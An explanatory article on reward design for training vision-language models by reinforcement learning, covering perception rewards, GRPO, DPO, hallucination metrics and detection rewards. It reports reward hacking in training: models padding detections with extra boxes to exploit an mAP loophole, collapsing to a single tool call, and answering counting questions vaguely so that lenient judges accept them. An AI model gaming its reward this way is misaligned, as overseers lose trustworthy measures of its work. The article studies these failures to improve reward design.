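# Reward signals for visual perception in training vision-language models

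## What a reward for visual perception is

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. After pretraining on images and text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a question, some procedure gives each response a number called a reward, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually use an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right. A perception reward scores how well the response reports what is in the image, separately from the final answer. Developers add one because a model can reach the right answer after misreading the image.

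### A right answer from a wrong reading

*Perception-R1* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from geometry. A circle with centre G and radius 26 has two chords, AC and DF, at equal distances from the centre. The perpendicular from G meets DF at E, and GE is 10. The task is to find DE. Since D lies on the circle, GD is a radius, and the right triangle DGE gives DE = √(26² − 10²) = 24.

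After training with an outcome reward, Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 24. Its working used a segment "RG" that isn't in the figure and gave the length of DG as 24, although DG is a radius, whose length is 26. The final answer was still right because the model put the correct lengths, 26 and 10, into the correct formula, though it mislabeled them. A program that compares only the final answer with the stored one gives this full marks. Before this training, the model had also answered 24 while inventing part of the figure, a right triangle OAE, so the outcome reward had no wrong answer to penalize.

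Such cases are common. Three annotators marked the model's responses to 50 problems from MathVista, a collection of math questions with images. Before training, the model answered 30 correctly, but 11 of those answers were based on a misreading of the image. After training, it answered 38 correctly, 15 of them based on a misreading. The number of images it read correctly rose only from 22 to 24. For an older model, Qwen2-VL-7B, correct answers rose from 19 to 28 and correct readings from 19 to 23. Neither change in reading was statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that perception did not change. The test uses only the problems where a model's reading was correct before training and wrong after, or the reverse. There were six of these for each model, and all six would have had to change in the same direction to reach significance.

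Better evidence comes from puzzles where a program can check the model's reading exactly. In *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) turned Sudoku grids and graph-colouring problems into images and trained small VLMs to copy out the puzzle before solving it. In samples of 2,500 responses, the outcome reward correlated at 0.65 to 1.00 with correct reasoning but only 0.34 to 0.43 with correct perception. The reward is a noisy signal of whether the copy is correct, because even a perfect copy gets no reward if the solution that follows contains an error.

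### The parts of a VLM and what a reward changes

A typical VLM has three parts. An image encoder divides the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. A connector converts these vectors into a form that the language model can process alongside the words of the question. In most current models, the connector is a linear projection, according to Xiao and colleagues. The language model then writes the response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

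Reinforcement learning treats the whole system as a policy, π<sub>θ</sub>(y | x), which gives the probability that a model with parameters θ writes response y to input x. Training adjusts θ, but developers choose which parts of the model to train, and this limits what a reward can change. In the main experiment of *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained only the language model and kept the encoder and connector fixed. With this setup, a reward can change how the language model uses the image vectors, but it cannot restore a detail that the encoder has lost.

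Rewards also differ in where the score comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between responses and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from a program or a known answer. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that RLVR scores the checkable answer and ignores the steps, so a sound derivation and an invented one earn the same reward if they reach the same answer. This allows reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure, even though RLVR looks harder to fool than RLHF.

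### GRPO: comparing responses within a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common algorithm for RLVR. It samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and gives each an advantage, which says how much better it scored than the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose four responses to the chord problem earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The algorithm then maximises

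$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big\{\min\big(s_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(s_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\delta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}\right]$$

Here s<sub>i,t</sub> is the probability of token t under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response. Training raises this ratio when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. The clip removes the incentive to move the ratio further once it has left a narrow band around 1. The KL term penalises drift from a fixed reference model, usually the model before training.

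All tokens in a response share one advantage. If one of the two right answers used the invented segment RG, the tokens that name RG get the same +1 as the tokens of the sound derivation. If one of the wrong answers read the figure correctly but then got the subtraction wrong, the tokens of its correct reading get −1.

When all four rewards in a group are 1, or all four are 0, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator.) Ye and colleagues give the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers as 1 − p<sup>G</sup> − (1 − p)<sup>G</sup>, where p is the chance that a single response is right and G is the number of responses. With four responses, this is 0.875 when p is 0.5, but only 0.34 when p is 0.9. The outcome reward therefore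 often provides no signal on questions that the model already answers well, including those it answers well for the wrong reasons.

A perception reward can restore the signal. Suppose four responses all give the right answer, but only two describe the figure correctly, and a correct description adds 1 point. The totals are 2, 2, 1 and 1, the advantages are again +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the update favours correct reading. Now suppose the group has one response of each kind: right answer and right reading, right answer and wrong reading, wrong answer and right reading, and both wrong. The totals are 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so the update no longer reinforces a right answer that came with a wrong reading. However, equal weights let a correct reading fully make up for a wrong answer, so the weight on perception matters.

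### DPO: learning from pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no numerical scores. It trains on pairs, each with a preferred response y<sub>w</sub> and a rejected response y<sub>l</sub> to the same input x. The loss is

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

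The first logarithm inside the brackets measures how much more likely training has made the preferred response, compared with a frozen reference model. The second does the same for the rejected response. Their difference, multiplied by β, is the margin. The function σ turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the preferred response wins. The negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is small. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, because a smaller change in probabilities produces the same margin.

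The formula comes from the RLHF objective, which is to maximise a learned reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For the optimal policy, the reward of a response equals β log(π<sub>θ</sub>/π<sub>ref</sub>) plus a term that depends only on the input. This term cancels when DPO subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same input, so DPO doesn't need a separate reward model.

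For an image of a dog alone on a red sofa, the preferred response might be "a dog lies on a red sofa" and the rejected one "a dog and a cat lie on a red sofa". At the start of training both ratios are 1, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, then with β = 0.1 the margin is 0.139 and the loss falls to about 0.626.

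The loss contains no information about which difference between the preferred and rejected responses matters. If the preferred responses in a dataset are also shorter, the model can lower its loss by learning to write shorter responses. The margin can also grow while both responses become less likely, as long as the likelihood of the rejected one falls faster.

### Sufficient and faithful descriptions

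Many perception rewards score a description that the model writes before it answers. A description is sufficient if a reader can answer the question from it without seeing the image. It is faithful if every statement in it is true of the image.

Neither property implies the other, as the chord problem shows. The description "RG is a radius, and GE is perpendicular to DF with length 10" is sufficient, because together with the radius of 26 given in the question it leads to the answer, 24. It is not faithful, because the figure has no segment RG. The description "a circle with centre G has two chords, AC and DF" is faithful but not sufficient, because it leaves out the length of GE.

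The literature does not distinguish "faithful" descriptions from "sufficient" ones. In *Vision-SR1*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) have the model answer a second time from its own description, without the image, and call the description "faithful" if that answer is right. This tests whether the description is sufficient, so a false description passes if it leads to the right answer. A description also passes if the model guesses correctly or takes a language shortcut, answering from the wording of the question or from general knowledge. Li and colleagues track these shortcuts separately with a language shortcut rate. Sufficiency also depends on which model reads the description, since a strong model can work from fewer facts than a weak one.

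Some designs test both faithfulness and sufficiency. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues asked a larger VLM to judge whether a description was faithful to the image and sufficient to answer the question. *Decoupling Perception from Reasoning for Hallucination-Resistant Video Understanding* (2025) uses two rewards. The first comes from an evaluator that checks the facts in each description against the matching video clip. The second depends on whether another model, answering from the descriptions alone, agrees with the policy's answer. This is a weaker test than comparison with a known answer, because both models can give the same wrong answer.

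### Measuring perception

A hallucination is a statement about the image that the image does not support. The oldest common measure of it is CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018 for image captions. It compares the objects that a caption mentions with a list of the objects in the image:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{mentioned objects that are not in the image}}{\text{all mentioned objects}}$$

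CHAIR<sub>s</sub> is the share of captions that mention at least one object that isn't in the image. Suppose an image contains a dog, a sofa, a lamp and a book, and the caption mentions a dog, a sofa and a cat. CHAIR<sub>i</sub> is 1/3 because one of the three mentioned objects, the cat, isn't in the image. The caption "a dog" would score a perfect 0, so CHAIR needs to be paired with recall, the share of the objects in the image that the caption mentions. Recall is 2/4 for the longer caption and 1/4 for the shorter one. A training method that lowers both CHAIR and recall may only have made the model say less. Both measures cover only a fixed list of objects, so they miss errors in colours, counts and chart values.

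POPE, which Yifan Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces captions with yes/no questions such as "Is there a cat in the image?". Half of the questions name an object that is present. The other half name an absent object, chosen at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or from objects that often appear alongside those in the image. The last group is the hardest. The answers are easy to score, but a biased model can score misleadingly well. A model that always answers yes gets 50% accuracy, perfect recall and an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 67%. Users of POPE therefore also report how often the model answers yes.

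Paired images close this gap. Ye and colleagues drew coordinate plots with labelled points and asked, "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" In one plot the lowest point, K8, lies at (−1, −1). In its twin K8 lies at (6, −1) and everything else is the same. The model gets credit only if it answers −1 for the first plot and 6 for the second:

$$\text{PairAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} C_{j,a}\,C_{j,b}$$

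C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a and b are the two images of pair j. A model that ignores the image and always gives its most likely answer will answer the same way for both images and score zero. The measure can also help identify gains that have little to do with seeing. In the same work, outcome-only training of a 3-billion-parameter model on geometry problems raised its accuracy on similar problems by 23.8 percentage points, but raised its pair accuracy at locating a named point in a plot by 1.8 points. The work also includes a control called blind training, which removes the images during training.

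Human marking covers what these automatic measures miss, but its results depend on the instructions annotators receive. The annotators for Xiao and colleagues counted a perception error only when an inaccurate visual description was essential for reaching the answer. *DyCo-RL* (2026) had annotators label individual tokens as visual or text-based and as correct or incorrect. They could see the reference answer but were told not to let it decide their labels. That instruction protects against the error in the chord problem, where a right answer makes the working look better than it is.

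Human marking is slow. *Beyond Final Answers* (Barrios and Jin, 2026) automates a version of it by comparing each step of a response with reference steps. In one example, a model was shown three game consoles and asked which was the smallest. It correctly picked the middle one but stated that this console was larger than the others. The answer earned full marks, while the steps scored 0.15 out of 1.

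### Telling perception errors from reasoning errors

Researchers sort a model's failures by cause to find out how much a perception reward could improve its performance. *Lost in Perception* (Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues, 2026) classifies errors of identification as perception errors and errors of derivation as reasoning errors. Perception errors include misdescribing the scene, misstating the principle that a diagram shows, and misreading its values. Reasoning errors include misunderstanding the task, applying the wrong concept, and miscalculating. The boundary is debatable in places, since a wrong account of the physics in a diagram could just as well count as a reasoning error.

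Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, provide a large recent count. Their benchmark has 522 questions about images and videos that people find easy, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. People scored 93.1% and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, 53.6%. Claude Opus 5 sorted 8,573 failed attempts by cause:

| Cause of failure | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
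| Perception: misjudging something visible, such as size or facing direction | 53% | 4,500 |
| Latent inference: misjudging something the image only implies, such as a motive | 41% | 3,500 |
| Reasoning: a wrong conclusion from correct facts | 5% | 430 |

The most common single causes were missing a decisive visual cue (21%) and misidentifying an object, person or role (20%). The share for perception is striking because the benchmark excludes questions that recognition alone could answer. But a model assigned the labels, and many of the inference failures would count as reasoning if the only two categories were perception and reasoning.

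The proportions differ on other tasks. On *MMGist* (2026), a broad benchmark, 41.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were reasoning failures and 22.8% were perception errors. On the chemistry questions of *ChemExplain* (2026), only 10 of GPT-5.4's 140 errors were in perception. The proportions also depend on the labelling rules. *Seeing with You* (2026) labels a failure as a perception error whenever a misreading caused the later mistakes, even if the reasoning also failed, which raises perception's share.

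A more direct approach is to give the model a correct description of the image and see whether its answer improves. Jaiswal and colleagues replaced diagrams with captions written by people. Averaged over five models from 2025, accuracy on school geometry problems rose from 46.9% to 73.2%. On olympiad geometry it rose only from 32.1% to 32.4%, which suggests that those problems were too hard for the models even with the diagram described in words.

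Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, did something similar for four VLMs on 17 benchmarks. They measured the share of a model's failures that disappeared when a stronger model described the image for it, and the share that disappeared when the stronger model instead reasoned from the weaker model's description. On MathVista, nominally a test of mathematical reasoning, better descriptions fixed more failures than better reasoning did for all four models. Reinforcement learning brought smaller gains on benchmarks where better descriptions would have helped more. This trend across benchmarks does not predict the result on any one of them, but it fits the weak link between outcome rewards and perception that Wu and colleagues measured.

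### Three questions to ask of a reward

The most important differences among perception rewards are where the correct answer comes from, what does the scoring, and whether the scorer has access to the image.

| Reward | Who supplies the correct answer? | Who does the scoring? | Does the scorer see the image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | The dataset | A program that compares answers | No |
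| Visual facts of Xiao and colleagues | A stronger model, whose solutions yield a list of facts | A text-only language model | No |
| Description test of Li and colleagues | The dataset | The policy, answering from its own description | No |
| Teacher reward of Wu and colleagues | Nobody; the judge relies on its own reading | A larger VLM | Yes |

The source of the correct answer limits how good the reward can be. A known final answer is usually reliable but contains little information about the image. A list of visual facts covers more of the image, but someone has to write it, and the model is trained to match any mistakes in it. Without either, the reward is only as good as the scorer's own reading of the image.

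An external verifier is any scorer outside the policy, whether a rule, an annotation, a person or another model. If the policy computes the reward, the reward is self-judged, even when the calculation also uses a known answer. Self-judged rewards don't require running a second model, but the policy is likely to overlook the same things when scoring as when answering.

A scorer without the image can test whether a description is sufficient to answer the question, or whether it matches a list of facts. It cannot detect a false statement, such as the one about segment RG, if the list does not cover it and the answer stays the same. A scorer with the image can in principle catch that error if it reads the figure better than the policy did.

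## Rewards computed from known answers

When a question asks where an object is or what species a flower belongs to, the answer describes what is in the image. A program can therefore reward perception directly by comparing the answer with an annotation, and training needs no judge. The annotations can come from the large labelled image datasets that computer vision researchers built before VLMs existed. Researchers can also create them, for example by inserting an error into a caption or by rotating an image and asking for the angle.

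### Scoring a box by its overlap

In object detection, a model marks each object with a bounding box, a rectangle given by the coordinates of two opposite corners. The usual score for a box is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and annotated boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If the annotated box runs from (0,0) to (10,10) and the predicted box from (5,0) to (15,10), each has an area of 100 and they share 50. Together they cover 100 + 100 − 50 = 150, so the IoU is 50/150, or 1/3.

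IoU suits GRPO because it gives partial credit. If four responses to the same prompt have IoUs of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, their advantages are about +1.3, +0.4, −0.4 and −1.3, so the update reinforces the 0.9 box more than the 0.6 box. A pass/fail reward with a threshold of 0.5 would give both boxes the same reward.

In *Visual-RFT*, Liu, Sun and colleagues used IoU to train Qwen2-VL, an older Alibaba model. The model reasons first and then lists its boxes, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. The reward has three terms:

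$$R_d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{IoU}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_{c,i} + R_{\text{format}}$$

Here n is the number of predicted boxes. A program matches them with the annotated boxes and sets the IoU to 0 for any box that has no match or whose IoU is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the box in the example above would score 0 instead of 1/3. The confidence score r<sub>c,i</sub> equals the stated confidence c<sub>i</sub> if the box matched and 1 − c<sub>i</sub> if it did not. The format term checks that the reasoning and the answer are inside the required tags.

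Suppose a photo shows one dog. A response with a single box, an IoU of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.8 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.7. If the response adds a second box that matches no object, with a confidence of 0.3, the average IoU falls to 0.4 and the average confidence score to 0.8, for a total of 2.2. The reward therefore discourages extra boxes, but because n counts only predictions, it does not discourage missed objects. In a photo of three dogs, the single box still earns 2.7, while three boxes with IoUs of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and a confidence of 0.9 each earn a total of 2.6.

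The confidence term also encourages overconfidence, because a stated confidence of 1 earns the highest average reward whenever a match is more likely than not. If a box has a 70% chance of matching, a stated confidence of 0.7 earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while a stated confidence of 1 earns 0.7.

For classification, the reward is 1 for the right label and 0 for a wrong one, plus the format term. Neither reward scores the reasoning before the answer, so a response that names the right flower after describing petals that aren't there gets the full reward.

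Liu and colleagues used the same small sets of images to compare training with their rewards against supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the annotated answers. These results are for the 2-billion-parameter model. Classification scores are the percentage of answers that are correct. Detection scores are mean average precision (mAP), which reflects both the share of predicted boxes that are correct and the share of objects detected, averaged over categories.

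| Test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | *Visual-RFT* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, 1 image per class | 56.0 | 51.7 | 80.3 |
| Classification, 8 images per class | 56.0 | 60.3 | 85.1 |
| Detection, 8 common categories, 1 image each | 19.6 | 19.5 | 33.6 |
| Detection, 8 common categories, 8 images each | 19.6 | 30.2 | 47.4 |
| Detection, 6 rare categories, up to 10 images each | 4.0 | 10.0 | 19.4 |
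| Detection, 17 categories absent from training | 9.6 | 16.7 | 27.9 |

The mAP gains suggest that the model did not learn to mark one object and stop, although the reward would have allowed it. The classification gains are harder to attribute to better perception. With one training photo per class, accuracy at telling car models apart rose from 56.8% to 93.8%. One photo can hardly show what a car looks like from every side, so the reward more likely taught the model to use distinctions it had learned in pretraining. The advantage over supervised fine-tuning shrinks as the model gets larger. On the 17 new categories, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 32.3 with the reward and 26.9 with supervised fine-tuning.

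### A detection reward that paid for extra boxes

mAP is the standard test score for detection, so it looks like a natural reward. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-R1*, tried it on Qwen2.5-VL-3B and got a worse detector than they had started with.

The cause was that the official scoring tool for COCO, a widely used detection dataset, skips any category that has no annotated object in the image. Each training prompt lists things to find, including a few that are not in the image. Suppose the prompt asks for dogs, cats and bicycles and the image contains one dog. A response that marks only the dog gets the same mAP as one that also adds six boxes for cats and three for bicycles. A model that is unsure whether a category is present therefore loses nothing by guessing and sometimes gains.

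The model learned to name every category. Its responses grew much longer during training, especially without the KL penalty, and filled up with duplicate boxes. The problem showed up on the full COCO test, where the evaluation tool counts the false boxes because every category appears somewhere in the test set.

Shen and colleagues fixed this by multiplying the reward by a penalty for extra boxes:

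$$R = \min\left(1,\ \frac{L_{\text{gt}}}{L_{\text{pred}}}\right)\cdot \text{mAP}$$

L<sub>gt</sub> is the number of annotated boxes, and L<sub>pred</sub> is the number of predicted boxes. The response with ten boxes for one dog now receives a tenth of its previous score.

| Training of the 3B model | mAP on filtered COCO | Score on OVDEval, a harder detection test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 25.5 |
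| Supervised fine-tuning | 18.5 | 26.5 |
| Plain mAP reward | 11.8 | 21.7 |
| mAP reward with the penalty | 21.1 | 31.0 |

With the penalty, the model also began to reason about which of the listed objects were present before it drew boxes. But the penalty made the model cautious, so precision (the share of predicted boxes that are right) improved more than recall (the share of objects found). For the 32-billion-parameter model, precision rose by 16.8 points and recall by only 1.1.

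The loophole in this case came from what the program left out of the count, as the annotations and arithmetic were both correct. *PointRL* (2026), which trains models to point at objects instead of drawing boxes around them, includes similar precautions from the start. Its reward checks that the points cover all the targets, that their number is right, and that none are duplicates. It also has terms to discourage shortcuts such as copying a reference mark from the prompt.

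### Finding a planted error

A long caption covers far more of an image than a few boxes do, but a program can't reliably grade 200 words of free text. In *ViCrit* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues get around this by asking the model to find a mistake in a caption that someone else wrote.

They start from PixMo-Cap, a collection of images with detailed captions by people, 196 words long on average. GPT-4 picks one phrase in a caption and replaces it with a false one that is visually similar and plausible. If the caption mentions a red sofa, for instance, the altered version might mention an orange one. The false phrase must be plausible, since a phrase that clashed with the rest of the text would give itself away without the image. From 384,000 images, this produced 875,000 altered captions. The model sees the image and the altered caption and must quote the false phrase. The reward is

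$$r = 0.9\,r_{\text{answer}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{format}}$$

where r<sub>answer</sub> is 1 if the quoted words match the planted phrase and 0 otherwise. The match is slightly lenient, as the model may also copy neighbouring words from the caption. The rule sets no stated limit on these extra words, so a model could in principle pass by copying out the whole caption. The 7B model evidently did not depend on this, because its score on a separate test that demands the exact phrase rose from 21.9% to 35.6%.

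Wang and colleagues argue that the task is as demanding as writing a perfect caption, since a critic that can catch any error must perceive the entire scene. This is true of false statements but not of omissions, because the critic never has to notice an object that the caption leaves out. The reward is also reliable only if everything else in the caption is true. Some PixMo-Cap captions contain real mistakes, which OpenAI's o3 and human annotators corrected for the test set. During training, a response that points out such a mistake gets no reward for its answer.

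The training transferred to other tasks. Average accuracy on eight general benchmarks rose from 50.6% to 53.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 59.8% to 63.2% for the 72B version. Some of the largest gains were on diagrams and charts, though in a sample of the training images only 10% were documents or charts and 7% were abstract images. The 72B model improved from 53.3% to 59.8% on MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams, and the 7B model improved from 41.4% to 47.8% on CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts.

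The share of captions with at least one invented object (CHAIR<sub>s</sub>) fell from 28.0% to 25.2% for the 7B model and from 26.4% to 21.0% for the 72B model. The main results don't include recall, so shorter captions could explain part of the fall.

The results on planted errors themselves are less even. These are the percentages of errors found, by type:

| Type of planted error | 7B before | 7B after | 72B before | 72B after |
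|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 23.8 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 48.8 |
| Count | 12.5 | 38.8 | 26.3 | 40.0 |
| Spatial relation | 9.9 | 6.2 | 28.4 | 17.3 |
| Text in the image | 45.6 | 21.5 | 54.4 | 25.3 |

Accuracy on errors in text fell by about half in both models. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to an imbalance in the training data. If few of the planted errors involve text, a model can raise its reward by focusing on other kinds of error. But both models improved on CharXiv, which requires reading text, so the loss may be confined to the error-finding task. For the 72B model, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and its overall score rose only from 42.4% to 43.0%.

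### Puzzles that supply their own labels

*ViCrit* still needs captions by people. Self-supervised learning does without annotations altogether. A program alters an image and asks the model what it did, so it always knows the right answer. Researchers have long used such puzzles to pretrain image encoders. In *SSL4RL* (2025), Guo, Zhou and colleagues turned four of them into rewards for GRPO, each worth 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

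- **Rotation:** the program turns the image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the model names the angle.
- **Position:** the program cuts out a patch, and the model says which quarter of the image it came from.
- **Jigsaw:** the program shuffles the four quarters, and the model identifies the arrangement.
- **Contrastive:** the program crops, blurs or recolours images, and the model says whether two views come from the same original.

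The experiments trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on each puzzle separately, then tested it on MMBench, a broad set of questions about images, and on ImageNet photos, for which it had to choose the right label from 200 candidates. They also included harder versions of the puzzles, with 45-degree rotations, nine pieces instead of four, or stronger distortions.

| Training puzzle | MMBench | MMBench, harder puzzle | ImageNet, 200 choices |
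|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | – | 57.1 |
| Rotation | 80.4 | 79.2 | 58.5 |
| Position | 80.1 | 81.0 | 67.1 |
| Jigsaw | 77.8 | 75.1 | 60.8 |
| Contrastive | 69.3 | 77.9 | 61.8 |

Training on the rotation and position puzzles raised MMBench scores the most, while training on the contrastive puzzle lowered them. Guo and colleagues think the contrastive puzzle was too easy because its distortions were mild, which fits the fact that scores recovered when the distortions were stronger. Rotation looks easy to a person, but the untrained model did little better than chance at it, perhaps because nearly all the photos it had seen were upright. The ranking also depends on the test, since the contrastive puzzle beat rotation on ImageNet, where the model must recognise an object regardless of lighting and framing. Training on all four puzzles at once gave 78.8% on MMBench, less than training on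 rotation or position alone.

Two details weaken the MMBench result as evidence of better perception. First, the roughly 4,000 training images came from MMBench itself, so the model practised on the test pictures, although it never saw the benchmark's answers during training. Second, the 3B model's accuracy on questions about social relations, such as how two people in a photo are related, rose from 38% to between 81% and 88% after training on any one of the puzzles, including the contrastive one that lowered its overall score. The untrained 7B model scored 92% on these questions. Matching blurred crops is unlikely to teach a model about families and colleagues. The 3B model probably had some other trouble with these questions, such as how it chose or worded its answers, and almost any reinforcement learning may have fixed it.

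Larger models gain less. The best puzzle raised the 7B model's MMBench score from 86.4% to 87.7%, and using finer grids in the jigsaw and position puzzles did not improve results significantly. Gemma 3 4B, a Google model of a different design, gained 2.9 points. *SSL-R1* (Xie, Tonioni and colleagues, 2026) later derived rewards from images in a similar way and improved Qwen2.5-VL on 13 benchmarks covering fine detail, spatial understanding and how the parts of a scene fit together.

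### From the trained task to ordinary questions

An exact reward measures performance only on its own task. Researchers have to test separately whether training a model to find rotated photos also makes it better at reading charts.

The evidence for transfer is strongest between closely related tasks. Shen and colleagues used a reward to train a model to draw boxes around objects from descriptions of their appearance or position, such as a man in a blue shirt. They tested it on LISA-Grounding, where the model must work out which object is meant, for example by knowing what a goalkeeper does. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 63.1%, while supervised fine-tuning on the same data lowered it to 54.8%. When Liu and colleagues trained on flowers and tested on pets, supervised fine-tuning lowered accuracy well below its starting point, but training with the reward did not.

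Training data can matter almost as much as the reward. With the same penalised mAP reward, training on COCO lowered the 3B model's score on COCO's test images from 14.2 to 12.6, while training on another dataset, D³, raised it from 14.2 to 21.1. COCO's queries are single words such as "car", while D³'s are full descriptions, and Shen and colleagues suspect that the more detailed queries forced the model to reason about the image.

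Gains on general benchmarks, like those *ViCrit* and *SSL4RL* report, are closer to what developers want but harder to interpret. A model may score higher because it sees more, reasons at greater length, or follows the answer format more reliably. Comparing scores before and after training can't separate these causes, but paired images that differ in one detail can help, as can a control run that trains without images.

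### What developers disclose about their rewards

Developers of large models combine many such rewards. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on Alibaba's successor to Qwen2.5-VL, describes two stages of reinforcement learning. The first uses only about 30,000 questions, covering mathematics, coding, logic, visual grounding (locating what a phrase refers to) and visual puzzles, all with answers that rules or code can check. The developers sampled 16 responses to each question with images and dropped the question if none was correct. They also dropped questions with a pass rate above 90%. Questions that are too hard or too easy produce few differences in reward for the algorithm to learn from.

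The second stage covers general questions about images, captioning, reading text, parsing documents, grounding and reading clocks. Some tasks target false associations learned in earlier training. In "counter-intuitive object counting", for example, the number of objects in the image presumably differs from the usual number, so giving the usual number earns no reward. Rules score the responses they can check. For the rest, Qwen2.5-VL-72B or the text model Qwen3 compares the response with a reference answer, which the developers say avoids marking down correct responses with unusual wording.

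The report also describes a case of reward hacking. Alibaba trained the model to call tools while working on an image, with one reward for a right answer and another for sound reasoning about the tool's output. The model increasingly made only one tool call, however hard the task was. Alibaba then added a reward that compares the number of calls with a target that Qwen2.5-VL-72B had estimated in advance.

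The account of these stages gives no formula for the grounding reward, no overlap threshold and no weights. It also includes no experiment that removes the visual rewards to measure their effect, so the model's high benchmark scores are not evidence that any one of them helped.

The grounding reward in *Youtu-VL* (2026) gives full marks for an IoU of at least 0.5 and a score proportional to the IoU below that. This tolerates small disagreements over where an object ends, but it doesn't reward tightening a box further once the IoU reaches 0.5. Detection uses mAP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, and counting requires an exact match when the numbers are small. For text in images, the reward is based on exact match for spotting words and on edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into another) for transcribing structured content.

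Matching the scoring rule to the task measurably improves results. *Vero* (2026), an open recipe for training visual reasoning, scores each type of question with its own method. Replacing these methods with a single program for checking mathematical answers cut the average score from 57.2 to 51.8, with the largest drop in captioning and instruction following. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) explains that one rule can't work for every task because "43" and "43.0" are the same answer in mathematics but different answers when copying text from an image.

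A known answer protects the reward from exploitation only if responses are compared with it correctly. In pilot experiments for the GLM models, language models judged whether responses matched the known answers. After more than 500 training iterations, the policy began to answer counting questions with "a correct number between 0 and 10", and some of the judges accepted it. An exact-match rule would have scored that answer 0. The developers now recommend unit-testing each scoring method on typical responses and correcting it wherever it gives the wrong score.

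## Preference pairs scored by the model or by another model

A program cannot check responses to a prompt like "Describe this image in detail" against a stored answer, because many different descriptions are correct. DPO needs only a ranking of two responses, but a person or a model still has to provide it. People are slow at this, and rankings from a proprietary model such as GPT-4V are expensive.

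Two methods from 2024 use open models instead. Calibrated Self-Rewarding (CSR) ranks a model's responses by how likely the model was to write them and by how well they match the image according to a second model. RLAIF-V splits each response into claims and has an open VLM check each one. Both methods greatly reduce measured hallucination, but an audit from November 2026 found that the same model without this training can achieve much of the reduction by ending its captions early.

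### How CSR builds a pair

Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, trained LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM from 2023, on pairs of its own responses. They argue that a model learns less from pairs from outside sources because it can easily tell the rejected response from the preferred one. In a test on 500 samples, LLaVA could tell the two apart more easily when GPT-4 had edited the rejected response than when LLaVA had written it.

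The training data consist of about 13,000 images with prompts that ask for a detailed description or for complex reasoning. CSR builds one pair for each prompt:

1. The model samples several candidates for the first sentence.
2. A formula gives each sentence a reward.
3. The search keeps the sentences with the highest and the lowest rewards, and the model samples several continuations of each.
4. This repeats until the responses are complete. The reward of a response is the sum of its sentence rewards.
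5. The response with the highest reward becomes the preferred one, and the response with the lowest becomes the rejected one.

DPO then trains the model on all the pairs. The loop runs three times on the same images and prompts. In each round, the latest model generates new responses and also serves as the reference model for DPO.

The reward of a sentence s combines two scores:

$$R_T(s)=\prod_{t} P(w_t \mid x, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),\qquad R_I(s)=\max\big(100\cos(F_I(v),F_T(s)),\,0\big)$$

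$$R(s)=\lambda R_I(s)+(1-\lambda)R_T(s),\qquad \lambda=0.9$$

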